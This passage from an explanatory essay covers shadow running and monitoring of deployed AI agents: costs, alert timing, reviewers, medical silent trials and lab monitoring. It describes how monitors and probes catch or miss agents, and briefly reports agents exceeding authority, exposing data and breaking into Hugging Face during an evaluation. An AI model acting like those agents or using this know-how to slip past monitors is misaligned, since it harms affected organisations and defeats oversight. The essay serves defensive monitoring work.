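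The confirmation time, the wait to see whether a difference persists, is much harder to copy. A flight-control computer recalculates its order to a control surface many times a second, and the surface moves only a little in the meantime. But a refund happens once and is complete as soon as the payment service accepts it, so a shop that waited would have to hold the payment or accept the loss. The nearest equivalent for a single action is to run the shadow again.

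Confirmation time works better for quantities that build up, such as the kettle payments in the earlier example. The shop could raise an alert when the primary's total exceeds a free-running shadow's by $20 for three claims in a row. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers waiting-time policies for break-in alarms as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all.

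A lasting difference between two agents also may not indicate a fault. Two channels that calculate an elevator position from the same readings should get nearly the same number, so a large, lasting difference between them does indicate a fault. But one agent may consistently propose a refund where the other proposes a replacement toaster, and both may be right.

### Alerting afterwards or holding the action

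Pramod and colleagues measured how little time a monitor may have to catch an agent doing harm. They assembled about 6,200 agent transcripts and marked a harm window in each harmful one, from when the agent first committed to something harmful until it completed the harmful goal. An alert counted as timely only if it fell within this window. When users had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, the typical window lasted 10 messages. For prompt injections it lasted only 2, so a monitor may have just one chance to stop a tool call. Even monitors that were good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones often raised their first alert outside the window on the split requests.

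Most review is slower than that. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes of completion, and that faster reviews could eventually allow checks before an agent acts. Srikumar and Nguyen describe an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

A quick alert is of little use if staff don't act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through its network during an evaluation. On-call staff investigated and decided not to stop the evaluation. Weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new tools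 should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation.

Holding an action until the comparison finishes prevents the loss, but customers affected by false alerts then have to wait for a reviewer. That is 500 people a day with one threshold for everything, and 39 with the separate thresholds. Most refunds can wait a few hours. The shop could hold the payment and the email announcing it while letting the agent continue with lookups.

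Waiting can also cause harm. If a bank's agent proposes to freeze a stolen card and its shadow disagrees, delaying the freeze gives the thief more time. A designer therefore has to choose a default for each kind of action, including what happens if no reviewer responds. The default should be to hold the refund and to freeze the card, which the bank can unfreeze later.

Lu also distinguishes tests from live use. If an agent breaks out of an inner test environment but remains inside an outer one, evaluators may learn more by watching it closely than by stopping it. But they should stop it at once if it could affect real systems or people.

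### What the reviewer needs

If an alert gives only a score, such as 0.9, the reviewer must still do most of the investigation. Lu recommends giving reviewers the possible consequences of an action, the evidence, the assumptions behind the assessments, and the points of uncertainty and disagreement. In the toaster case, the reviewer should see the two amounts side by side, the first step at which the runs diverged, the customer's message, the order record and the refund rule that applies. The reviewer also needs to know whether the payment has already gone out.

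The records must show the information each agent had at the time, because both proposals may have been reasonable if the order changed between the two lookups. The display should also mark any simulated or fixed replies that the shadow received. If the agents differ after the shadow gets a simulated "ok" from the payment service, the test setup may be the cause.

It may help to hide which proposal came from the primary agent until the reviewer has decided, because a reviewer who trusts that agent could otherwise approve its answer out of habit. The reviewer should also read the order and the customer's message before either agent's explanation, because a well-written explanation can make a wrong payment look reasonable. The form needs options for "both acceptable", "both wrong" and "can't tell", as well as for each proposal.

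A reviewer needs both access to the records and knowledge of the work. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank's agent that may have broken a rule while signing up a client. To decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, the reviewer needs expertise in banking rules as well as skill at sorting alerts.

Even experienced reviewers make mistakes. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that security analysts recognise about 85% to 90% of genuine incidents and correctly dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. At those rates, the shop's reviewers would catch about eight of the nine harmful runs in the original example, but they would also uphold 100 to 150 of the 500 false alerts and refuse refunds to customers who deserved them. With 39 false alerts, they would wrongly uphold 8 to 12. Refund reviewers may do better or worse than security analysts, and the shop can measure their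 accuracy by adding old cases with known answers to the queue. Ndichu and colleagues suggest also tracking the share of alerts that nobody investigates and how much reviewers' accuracy declines during a shift.

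## What shadow running costs

Reviewers are only part of the expense, because a shop that shadows every run also pays for a second agent. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent itself. The shop also has to compare the runs, store them, and maintain the software that keeps the shadow from acting:

```
daily cost = runs × share shadowed × (shadow + comparison + storage)
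             + copied environments + upkeep
```

If the shop handles 10,000 runs a day at 40 cents each, the primary costs $4,000 a day. A full shadow adds about $4,000, and a shadow that repeats a random 5% of runs adds about $200.

### Where the money goes

Most of the 40 cents pays for tokens. *Insights Generator* (2026), which tests ways of searching large collections of agent runs for patterns, gives list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $1 and $5. Suppose the refund agent uses the larger model and calls it eight times per run. The first call reads 4,000 tokens, and each step adds 1,000 to the history, half of them written by the model. Every call reads the whole history again:

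```
input  = 4,000 + 5,000 + … + 11,000 = 60,000 tokens   → $0.30
output = 8 × 500                    =  4,000 tokens   → $0.10
```

This makes long runs disproportionately expensive. A 16-step run would read 184,000 tokens and cost $1.12, nearly three times as much as an eight-step run.

Comparing two amounts with ordinary code costs almost nothing. If Haiku judges every pair of runs, reading 5,000 tokens and writing 500 for each pair, the comparison adds $75 a day. Storing the text is cheaper. The two transcripts for each pair take up about 100 kilobytes, so a day's runs fill about a gigabyte, which costs about 24 cents to keep for a year at two cents per gigabyte per month.

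Srikumar and Nguyen are more pessimistic, arguing that a bank that logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call would find it impractically expensive to keep and process the records. For a text-based agent, disk space is unlikely to be the main problem. They also point out that the records are spread across several companies that don't share them, and collecting them could take a lot of work. Searching the records afterwards needn't be expensive. The systems that *Insights Generator* compared cost an average of $5 to $44 per analysis of a collection.

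Upkeep is easier to underestimate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a monitor for the company's coding agent, calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance. Engineers have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. If this takes the shop's engineer one day a week at $1,000, it costs about $140 a day, however few runs the shop shadows:

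| Daily cost | Full shadow | 5% sample |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow's computation | $4,000 | $200 |
| Comparison by a small model | $75 | $4 |
| Storage for a year | Under $1 | Under $1 |
| Environments and upkeep | $140 | $140 |
| Total | About $4,215 | About $344 |

These figures apply to a shop that rents its models and pays by the token. If the shadow is a different model from the primary, a shop with its own servers has to keep it in memory even when using it for only 5% of runs, so sampling saves less. An identical copy avoids this because it can share the primary's server. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that reuses the agent's own model and needs only one extra list of a few thousand numbers. The paper compares this with a method that simulates the agent's next steps, which has to hold a second model in memory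 and run it several times per step.

### Measured overheads

Zhu and colleagues estimate that MELON, which repeats each step with the user's task hidden, doubles the number of model calls and so roughly doubles the bill. According to He and colleagues, AttriGuard, which repeats each step with weakened material, uses about twice as many tokens as an undefended agent, and CaMeL, in which one model plans the task without seeing any outside material, uses about five times as many. CaMeL is a useful comparison, though not a shadow, because it also stopped every fixed attack in their tests.

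The detailed measurements vary more than these round numbers suggest. The table shows the cost of each defence relative to the same agent without one:

| Defence | Input tokens, Llama 3.3 70B | Input tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Time, Llama | Time, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 1.8× | 0.9× | 2.1× | 1.4× |
| AttriGuard | 2.0× | 1.1× | 2.9× | 2.8× |
| CaMeL | 3.9× | 10.6× | 7.4× | 14.4× |

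MELON and AttriGuard appear to add almost no token use on Gemini because He and colleagues measured them under attack. The undefended agent spent many tokens carrying out the attacker's instructions, while the defences cut that work short. In a system that rarely faces attacks, the defences would probably come closer to doubling token use.

The token counts also leave out helper models, such as AttriGuard's rewriter and judge, which affect only the reported running time. Total token use is therefore somewhat higher than the table shows.

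### Classifiers and transcript readers

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers it uses to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons add roughly 1% more computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The often-quoted figure of more than 20% is out of date. It comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which reported 23.7% more computation for the previous system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new system's overhead is 3.5% of its predecessor's. That works out to about 0.8% more computation, close to the 1% figure.

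Much of the saving comes from a linear probe, a simple formula applied to values the model has already calculated while writing its answer. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, or about 20,000 times as many. The probe screens all the traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

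The screening has to be so cheap because it runs on all the traffic. In an earlier design, a small language model screened everything and passed about 10% of it to the main classifier. The small model cost about a third as much as the main classifier to run on the same traffic, but it still accounted for 77% of the total cost.

The 1% figure doesn't apply to catching bad refunds, because these classifiers detect weapons content and wouldn't flag an $800 refund for a toaster. To build its own probe, the shop would need labelled examples of bad refunds and access to the model's internal values, which companies that rent out models usually don't provide.

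Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, trained a probe on an open model to predict when an agent was about to exceed its authority. Just before the action, the probe flagged 84% to 98% of violations, along with 7% to 14% of important actions that the agent was allowed to take. It used about a hundred-millionth of the agent's own computation. A language model that read the agent's history and reasoning was slightly better at this point, but it used about a billion times as much computation as the probe, which implies roughly ten times as much as the agent. The agents were fairly small, so this last ratio would probably be lower for a larger one.

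A monitor that reads transcripts can cost more than a full shadow. Pramod and colleagues calculate its cost from the tokens it reads and writes at each check. If the monitor rereads the whole history at every step, its cost, like the agent's, grows roughly with the square of the run's length. If it also reasons before each verdict, it writes ten to a hundred times as many tokens.

Applied to the refund agent, with 200 tokens for a short verdict and 2,000 for a reasoned one, the list prices give:

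| Method, applied to all 10,000 runs | Daily cost |
|---|---|
| Small model reads each finished transcript once | $130 |
| Small model checks every step, short verdict | $720 |
| Small model checks every step, with reasoning | $1,440 |
| Full shadow on the large model | $4,000 |
| Large model checks every step, with reasoning | $7,200 |

Anthropic limits the cost of its coding monitor by having it check only some actions and reason about even fewer. It doesn't check file reads or edits to files within the project. For other actions, the monitor first gives a one-word verdict, and it reasons only if that verdict is to block. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* tells users to expect at most "a small impact on token consumption, cost, and latency".

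The reasoning step reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. But the monitor's miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic says that in the missed cases, the monitor usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

### What random sampling misses

Sampling cuts the cost of a shadow more simply than any of these designs. Suppose the shop shadows 5% of runs and the comparison detects 80% of the faults in them. The chance of catching any one occurrence of a fault is 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. If the fault occurs n times, the chance of catching it at least once is:

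```
1 − (1 − 0.04)^n

n = 1:     4%
n = 17:   50%
n = 50:   87%
```

A sample is therefore quite good at finding a recurring fault, such as an update that makes the agent misread one kind of complaint. It is nearly useless against a single fraudulent payment, and it can't hold a payment in a run that the shop didn't sample. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend the kind of sampling that network engineers use, which may record only one data packet in a thousand. That works for problems that show up in the overall pattern of traffic, but a one-off theft leaves very little trace in such a pattern.

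The 87% assumes that each occurrence gives the shadow a fresh 80% chance. But if the shadow shares a misconception with the primary, it will miss the fault every time. Suppose instead that the shadow always detects 80% of the kinds of fault and never detects the rest. The chance of catching a fault that occurs 50 times is then:

```
0.80 × (1 − 0.95^50) ≈ 74%
```

Further occurrences can't raise this above 80%, and neither can a larger sample.

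Sampling also costs money by delaying detection. Under the original assumption, the shop would on average catch a fault at its 25th occurrence with a 5% sample, and at its first or second with a full shadow. If each occurrence overpays a customer by $720, the shop would overpay by about $17,000 more with the sample. The full shadow costs $3,800 more per day, so it would pay for itself only if a new fault of this size appeared every four or five days.

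### Choosing which runs to shadow

The shop can shadow many more harmful runs for about the same money if it can tell which runs are risky. In the earlier example, 600 of the 10,000 daily runs proposed refunds above $200, including 8 of the 10 harmful runs. Shadowing all 600 costs $240. A random 5% sample costs almost as much and contains an average of 0.5 harmful runs.

However, the shop only learns that a run is risky when the primary proposes the large refund. It can then have a free-running shadow do the whole task from the beginning while the customer waits, or give a teacher-forced shadow the history and ask only for the next action. The second option takes a single call, which costs at most 7 cents, or about $40 a day for all 600 runs, but the shadow inherits any mistake the primary made earlier in the run.

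Selecting by risk also leaves predictable gaps. If the agent wrongly refuses an $80 refund, the run contains no payment, so it won't look risky. Small overpayments are also missed because they stay below the limit. The shop can cover some of these gaps by also shadowing a random 5% of the other 9,400 runs, which brings the total cost to about $428 a day.

A cheap monitor could choose the runs instead. If a small model reads every finished transcript and passes 5.5% of them to the shadow, the two together cost about $350 a day. If the monitor flags 90% of harmful runs and the shadow detects 80% of those, the shop catches 72%. But the shadow loses much of its advantage, because it only checks runs the monitor has already flagged as odd.

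### Smaller models, cached text and parallel calls

At the list prices above, a shadow on the smaller model costs 8 cents per run, or $800 a day for full coverage. This saves $3,200 a day, but the smaller model will probably make more mistakes. If it disagrees with the primary on another 4% of runs, reviewers receive 400 more alerts a day, which take 67 hours to review at ten minutes each.

The loss in quality from using a smaller model also depends on the task. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on harmful requests that users had split into innocent-looking parts, and those that read the whole history still did well with only 2 billion parameters. On prompt injections, the best monitor of this kind fell from an AUROC of 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with 2 billion. A shop should therefore test a small shadow on its own cases first.

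Caching can save money without changing the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that the service reuses text it has already processed and charges less for rereading it. According to a calculation in UT Austin course slides, caching cut the bill for one long coding run by 82.4%, from $130.68 to $22.97.

If rereading costs a tenth of the normal price, the cost of the refund agent's run falls from 40 cents to about 18. A teacher-forced shadow on the same model could cost as little as 13 cents, because the primary has just processed exactly the same history. Most of that cost is for the tokens the shadow writes.

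This saving is easily lost. An ordinary cache reuses a prompt only up to the first difference, so a shadow given an altered complaint must process everything after the alteration again. Zhu and colleagues suggest caching for MELON because its two runs share so much text. But MELON changes the user's task near the start of the prompt, so an ordinary cache would mainly help the shadow reuse its own earlier steps. A different model can't use the primary's cache. Caching therefore saves the most when the shadow is an unaltered copy of the primary, but that kind of shadow is also the most likely to repeat the primary's mistakes.

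Running the shadow overnight has a similar drawback, because the cached text may expire before the shadow runs. According to the UT Austin slides, OpenAI normally keeps cached text for five to ten minutes of inactivity and at most an hour, though customers can choose a limit of 24 hours.

Calling both agents in parallel shortens the delay but doesn't lower the bill. The shop sends each step to both agents at once and waits for the slower reply. If each reply is equally likely to take any time between 2 and 6 seconds, one agent averages 4 seconds per step and the slower of two averages 4.7. Over eight steps, the customer waits about 37 seconds, compared with 32 for one agent alone and 64 if the two ran one after the other. The shop could shorten the delay further by waiting for the shadow only before payments.

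### When a shadow is worth the money

A permission limit is usually a better first safeguard. If the agent never needs to refund more than the customer paid, a rule in the payment software can enforce this on every run at almost no cost. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes this order at the company Gusto, where agents work with narrow permissions and guarded tools before the language-model monitor considers an action.

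Srikumar and Nguyen argue that such limits aren't enough, because they depend on someone predicting the failure. A shadow can catch failures nobody predicted, but only if the reference wouldn't fail in the same way. Without such a reference, the shop's extra $4,000 a day buys little protection against the errors that matter most.

The shop should also count only the harmful runs that the shadow catches and its other controls miss. Suppose a full shadow would catch 8 of the 10 harmful runs each day for $4,000, or $500 per catch. If a payment limit and a $130 monitor already catch 5 of those 8, the shadow adds only 3, at about $1,330 each. That could be reasonable for an agent that approves business loans, but it is too much for one that handles toaster refunds.

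A shadow is most worth using instead of a cheaper monitor when the only way to check an answer is to redo the work. A monitor can easily detect a payment to a stranger's account. It may have more trouble detecting that a plausible £40 refund should have been £65 because the customer had also paid for delivery and a warranty. A competent shadow would calculate the £65 itself. The difference must also be expensive enough to matter, and the shop must be able to act on the alert in time.

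These conditions are easiest to meet when the shop is testing an update. Staff already know the old agent and can use it as a reference, and the shadow has to run for only a limited time. At 40 cents per extra run, the 5,400 or so comparisons needed to detect a three-point rise in disagreement would cost about $2,160, roughly half the daily cost of a full shadow.

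## What shadow running has found in practice

Some of the most detailed reports of shadow running come from hospitals. A wrong prediction can harm a patient, so hospitals have good reason to test a model before anyone relies on it, and they usually learn later what happened to each patient. In what medical researchers call a silent trial, the model runs on current patients, but the staff who treat them don't see its output. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) also lists the names "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation".

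### A kidney model that failed on new patients

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model meant to predict from ultrasound images which infants with hydronephrosis would need surgery. Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, and some cases resolve without treatment. To find out which infants need surgery, doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some infants also have painful or invasive tests.

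It had done well on a random fifth of the original data. From August to December 2020, doctors treated new patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on the same scans and recorded its predictions. The researchers later compared these with the decisions to operate:

| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
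| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with age and side of the body added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with image format corrected | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model identified correctly, and specificity is the same share for unobstructed kidneys. In the first silent trial, the model classified all 523 kidneys as obstructed, although only 136 were.

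The main cause of the drop in accuracy was the image format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, most of the model's accuracy returned. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, because the new ones were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and their obstructions were distributed differently between left and right kidneys. But giving the model this information hardly helped.

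The original test couldn't have revealed this fault because its images came from the same collection as the training images. OpenAI's researchers had a similar problem when they forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour. They suspected that the software running the model caused their largest error.

The corrected result still overstated the model's performance, because the researchers had found the correction by experimenting on the same data. They therefore retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial with new data. Likewise, a shop that fixes its refund agent after a week of shadow running should test the new version on another week's messages.

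Even the final model would raise many false alarms. The second trial included 75 obstructed kidneys and 636 others. At the rates in the table, the model would flag about 74 of the obstructed kidneys and 305 of the others, so about four out of five flags would be wrong. The model could still help decide which infants can safely have fewer tests, because it would correctly clear 331 kidneys and miss about one obstruction. It would be much less useful for deciding whom to operate on.

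### What the predictions are compared with

Kwong and colleagues defined an obstructed kidney as one that ultimately required surgery, so the reference standard depends partly on the surgeons' judgement. If they operated on some children unnecessarily, a model that predicted those operations would be scored as correct.

A measured outcome leaves less room for this problem. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent test at GOSH, a children's hospital in London. In the first six months of 2024, a model predicted how long each of 1,052 heart patients would stay. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them, and the researchers compared them with the actual stays. Even this outcome depends partly on staff, who decide when a patient can go home.

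Researchers can also review a shadow system's outputs afterwards. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a case in Britain's National Health Service. The X-ray software ran in shadow mode, so radiologists didn't see its findings. The researchers used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents. Because the test didn't change anyone's care, local governance teams could approve it as a service evaluation.

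Silent running can also give cleaner evidence than live use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of medical AI after its initial development. One of these showed that a successful model may appear to get worse after launch because staff act on its warnings. If a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and a nurse prevents it, the prediction looks like a false alarm. In a silent run, staff don't see the predictions, so the predictions can't affect treatment.

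### How staff would respond

A silent trial also can't show how clinicians would use the output, or what mistakes they would make with it, because the output is hidden from them. One study in the review recorded a probable case of automation bias, in which a person relies too heavily on a machine's answer. Another found that AI assistance improved average performance but also led people to make some wrong changes to their decisions.

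Researchers can study some of these human factors separately during a silent trial. Kwong and colleagues measured how long their software took to use (less than a minute, without training), discussed it with clinicians and sent families a questionnaire. The answers showed that families didn't fully understand how the model would contribute to their children's care, and the team considered this when designing the final interface.

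It is unclear how often other silent trials do this. El Arab and colleagues put human factors in the same category as governance and hospitals' readiness, so they give no separate count. They describe the direct evidence from live monitoring as limited, concentrated in high-income countries and weighted towards radiology.

The trials also vary greatly in quality. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a global review led by the university's researchers found no formal guidelines for silent trials. Some trials used measures with little clinical value, while others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. A hospital could therefore report that its model had passed a silent trial without having tested much. The project behind the review is developing guidance, and its leader wants silent trials made mandatory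 before hospitals adopt AI tools.

### A language-model agent that read clinical notes

Most of these systems produce a single prediction. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of a system made of several language-model agents. The system reads doctors' notes to find six harmful side effects of a type of cancer treatment that activates the immune system. For each side effect, it decides whether it is present or past, grades its severity, and records whether the doctor attributed it to the treatment and how certain the doctor was.

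The agents detect and grade each side effect three times, and another agent resolves any disagreements. On 263 past notes, this raised the detection score (F1) from 0.78 for a single attempt to 0.92, but roughly doubled the cost to 2.1 cents per note. A simple search for 779 terms detected side effects about as well as some of the language models, though it couldn't grade them.

The researchers then ran the system silently from May to July 2025 on 884 new notes and compared its labels with human review. It did considerably worse:

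| Label | F1 on past notes | F1 in the silent test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the doctor blamed the treatment | 0.92–0.94 | 0.77 |
| How certain the doctor was | 0.93–0.95 | 0.80 |

The system's severity grades matched the human review on 62% of notes, a lower rate than in an earlier test. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in the patients and in how doctors wrote their notes. The exact size of the decline is uncertain because the two tests may have combined the labels differently.

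Some of the mismatches may also be human errors. In a separate experiment, 17 research staff labelled notes with and without the system's help. Without it, their agreement on severity was between 0.22 and 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the reviewers in the silent test varied as much, even a perfect system would often have disagreed with them. A hospital could measure this variation by having two people review the same notes independently, just as a shop can run its primary twice to see how much its output varies.

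With the system's help, agreement rose to between 0.82 and 0.85, and the typical time per note fell from about seven minutes to four. But agreement can rise because everyone accepts the same suggestion. The accuracy of the severity grades improved for eight participants and worsened for six, which is not evidence of a real improvement. The odds of a completely correct match rose by 45%, though this result was barely statistically significant.

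By these figures, the comparison can also require far more resources than running the shadow. Running the agents on all 884 notes would cost about $19, at 2.1 cents per note. Labeling the notes by hand would take one person roughly 100 hours, at seven minutes per note. A hospital whose staff already label every note could avoid most of this extra work.

This system is easier to shadow than a refund agent because it only reads notes and produces labels, so the researchers didn't have to simulate the results of blocked actions such as payments or emails. Its success or failure in silent mode is therefore little evidence of how well shadow running works for agents that change things.

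### Shadow mode in cars

Driving involves a long series of actions, which makes it harder to test silently. Tesla uses "shadow mode" for driving software that runs in customers' cars without controlling them. At a 2019 investor event, the company described using it for software that predicts when a car in the next lane is about to cut in. The software made predictions silently, the car recorded what the other driver did, and engineers used the mistakes to retrain the software.

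This is the company's own account. An outside researcher would need the recordings and the software's predictions to check how many faults the method found, or whether it made the cars safer. Without them, a large number of miles in shadow mode would be weak evidence, because most miles are easy and a system that isn't controlling the car can't cause a crash.

A prediction about another car is easy to check, since the other driver will cut in or stay in lane whatever the silent software predicts. The software's own driving decisions are harder to check. Suppose it would have braked sharply for a plastic bag that the human drove over. The recording shows that braking was unnecessary, but not whether a van behind would have stopped in time.

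As with a teacher-forced refund agent, small errors can look harmless, because the human keeps the car in the middle of the lane. Suppose the software proposes steering slightly too far left, enough to move the car 10 centimetres off course every second. This would differ only slightly from the human's steering, but if the software controlled the car and didn't correct the error, the car would be a metre off course after ten seconds.

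The silent software's choices never affect the car, so engineers also have to test it in a simulator or on the road with a driver ready to take over. Shadow mode is still useful for finding unusual situations to include in those tests. For example, engineers could search the recordings for every time the software would have braked for a plastic bag.

### Comparing two versions of a program

Ordinary software is easier to compare than a driver, especially when it only answers requests. Twitter's open-source tool *Diffy* (2015) sends each request to both a new version of a service and the last version known to work, then compares the responses. This lets developers find faults without writing a separate test for each part of the program.

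Two correct responses may still differ, for example because they include the time. Diffy measures this self-variation, or noise, by also sending the request to a second copy of the old version. It then counts how often each part of the response differs in both comparisons. For a service that returns information about refunds, 1,000 requests might give:

| Part of the response | New version differs from old | Two old copies differ | Likely explanation |
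|---|---|---|---|
| Time of response | 1,000 | 1,000 | Noise |
| Suggested products | 310 | 305 | Noise |
| Refund amount | 40 | 0 | A change in the new version |

Diffy compares total counts of differences because checking requests one at a time would raise false alarms. Suppose a response contains a value that is randomly true or false. On a quarter of requests, the two old copies will happen to match while the new version differs, which looks like a fault. Over many requests, the old copies differ from each other about as often as the new version differs from the old one, so Diffy ignores these differences.

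Noise can still hide a rare fault. If the new version suggested an unsuitable product in only five of the 1,000 cases, the table would probably look much the same. Twitter assumes that a new version has introduced no faults if its responses to a large and varied set of requests are similar to the old version's, but a rare request may not occur during the test. Twitter's announcement explains the method but doesn't say how many faults Diffy had caught, so the method's value is harder to judge.

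Microsoft's *Shadow Testing*, an engineering guide, lists Twitter and Airbnb among the companies using Diffy in production. In the description of a talk at QCon San Francisco, a Netflix engineer presents a similar tool that sends identical requests to two versions of a service, and claims that the tool's filters reduce noise to practically zero. The engineer adds that responses should stay the same if developers only reorganise a program's code, but that changing a feature should produce a particular kind of difference, and its absence would also indicate a fault. A shop that updates its refund agent to include delivery costs could check in the same way that refunds increase as expected.

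GitHub's Scientist, another open-source tool, compares two pieces of code inside a running program, such as the old and new versions of a refund calculation. It runs both in random order, records any difference and always returns the old code's result, even if the new code crashes. Because both versions run, Scientist isn't suitable for code that makes the payment.

### How companies evaluate deployed agents

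Companies that use AI agents seem to rely mainly on people to check them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. It focuses on 86 survey responses about agents in pilot or full use. Of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human review, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used rules; they could choose more than one. With only 31 answers, the true share using human review could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%.

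Of the 20 teams interviewed, 75% had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, live monitoring, and A/B tests, which give different users different versions. Shadow running doesn't appear among the methods in the main results, although some teams may have used it under another name or as part of their monitoring.

Some teams already had what they would need for shadow running. One kept older models running alongside newer ones because an update could break its agent. Pan and colleagues present this as a way to keep the service working, but the team could also have compared the two models' answers. Many other teams would have had trouble finding something to compare their agent with. Only 39% of developers of deployed agents had compared their agents with existing software or human work, and 26% reported that no meaningful baseline existed.

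Several teams prevented their agents from acting directly. One agent investigated faults in computer systems and wrote reports for engineers, but could not change the systems. Another recommended repairs, which engineers then carried out. This resembles shadow mode, but the engineers saw the agent's suggestion before they decided what to do. If they accepted nine out of ten suggestions, some of that agreement could come from the agent's influence. Kwong and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the model's predictions from the doctors. A company could do the same for a sample of faults, revealing the agent's suggestion only after the engineer had chosen a repair.

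The survey's participants came largely from the researchers' own networks and events, so the percentages may not represent companies in general. The percentages also describe practice in 2025, when 68% of the deployed agents took no more than ten steps before a person intervened, which would have made them fairly easy to shadow.

### What the AI laboratories disclose

The leading AI companies also monitor agents that their own staff use. Diario TI (2026), a technology news outlet, compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed about this monitoring by 30 October 2026. OpenAI's system begins with probes that read a model's internal activity. A language model then reviews the conversation and the agent's written reasoning, and an investigating agent reconstructs suspicious cases. For sensitive work, OpenAI also checks network records.

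Anthropic uses models weaker than the agents they monitor to review transcripts after the work is done, and it checks only a 0.2% sample of some of its traffic. At Google DeepMind, a prototype reviewed about a million coding tasks after agents had carried them out. The company used this work to develop a live monitor for its agent Gemini Spark.

None of these descriptions mentions a shadow copy that receives the same task and proposes its own actions, though the companies may use one without having published it. OpenAI's earlier test of unreleased models, in which a new model redid the ends of past coding sessions, is closer to shadow running. But that test used recordings to predict how a model would behave after release, rather than checking a working agent against a parallel copy.

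One possible reason to prefer transcript review is that the monitor doesn't have to be able to do the agent's job. A weaker model may recognise that an agent has tried to read a password file even if it couldn't have written the agent's program, but it would make a poor shadow. A company's newest model may also be more capable than any model the company trusts, which would leave the company without a suitable shadow for the hardest work.
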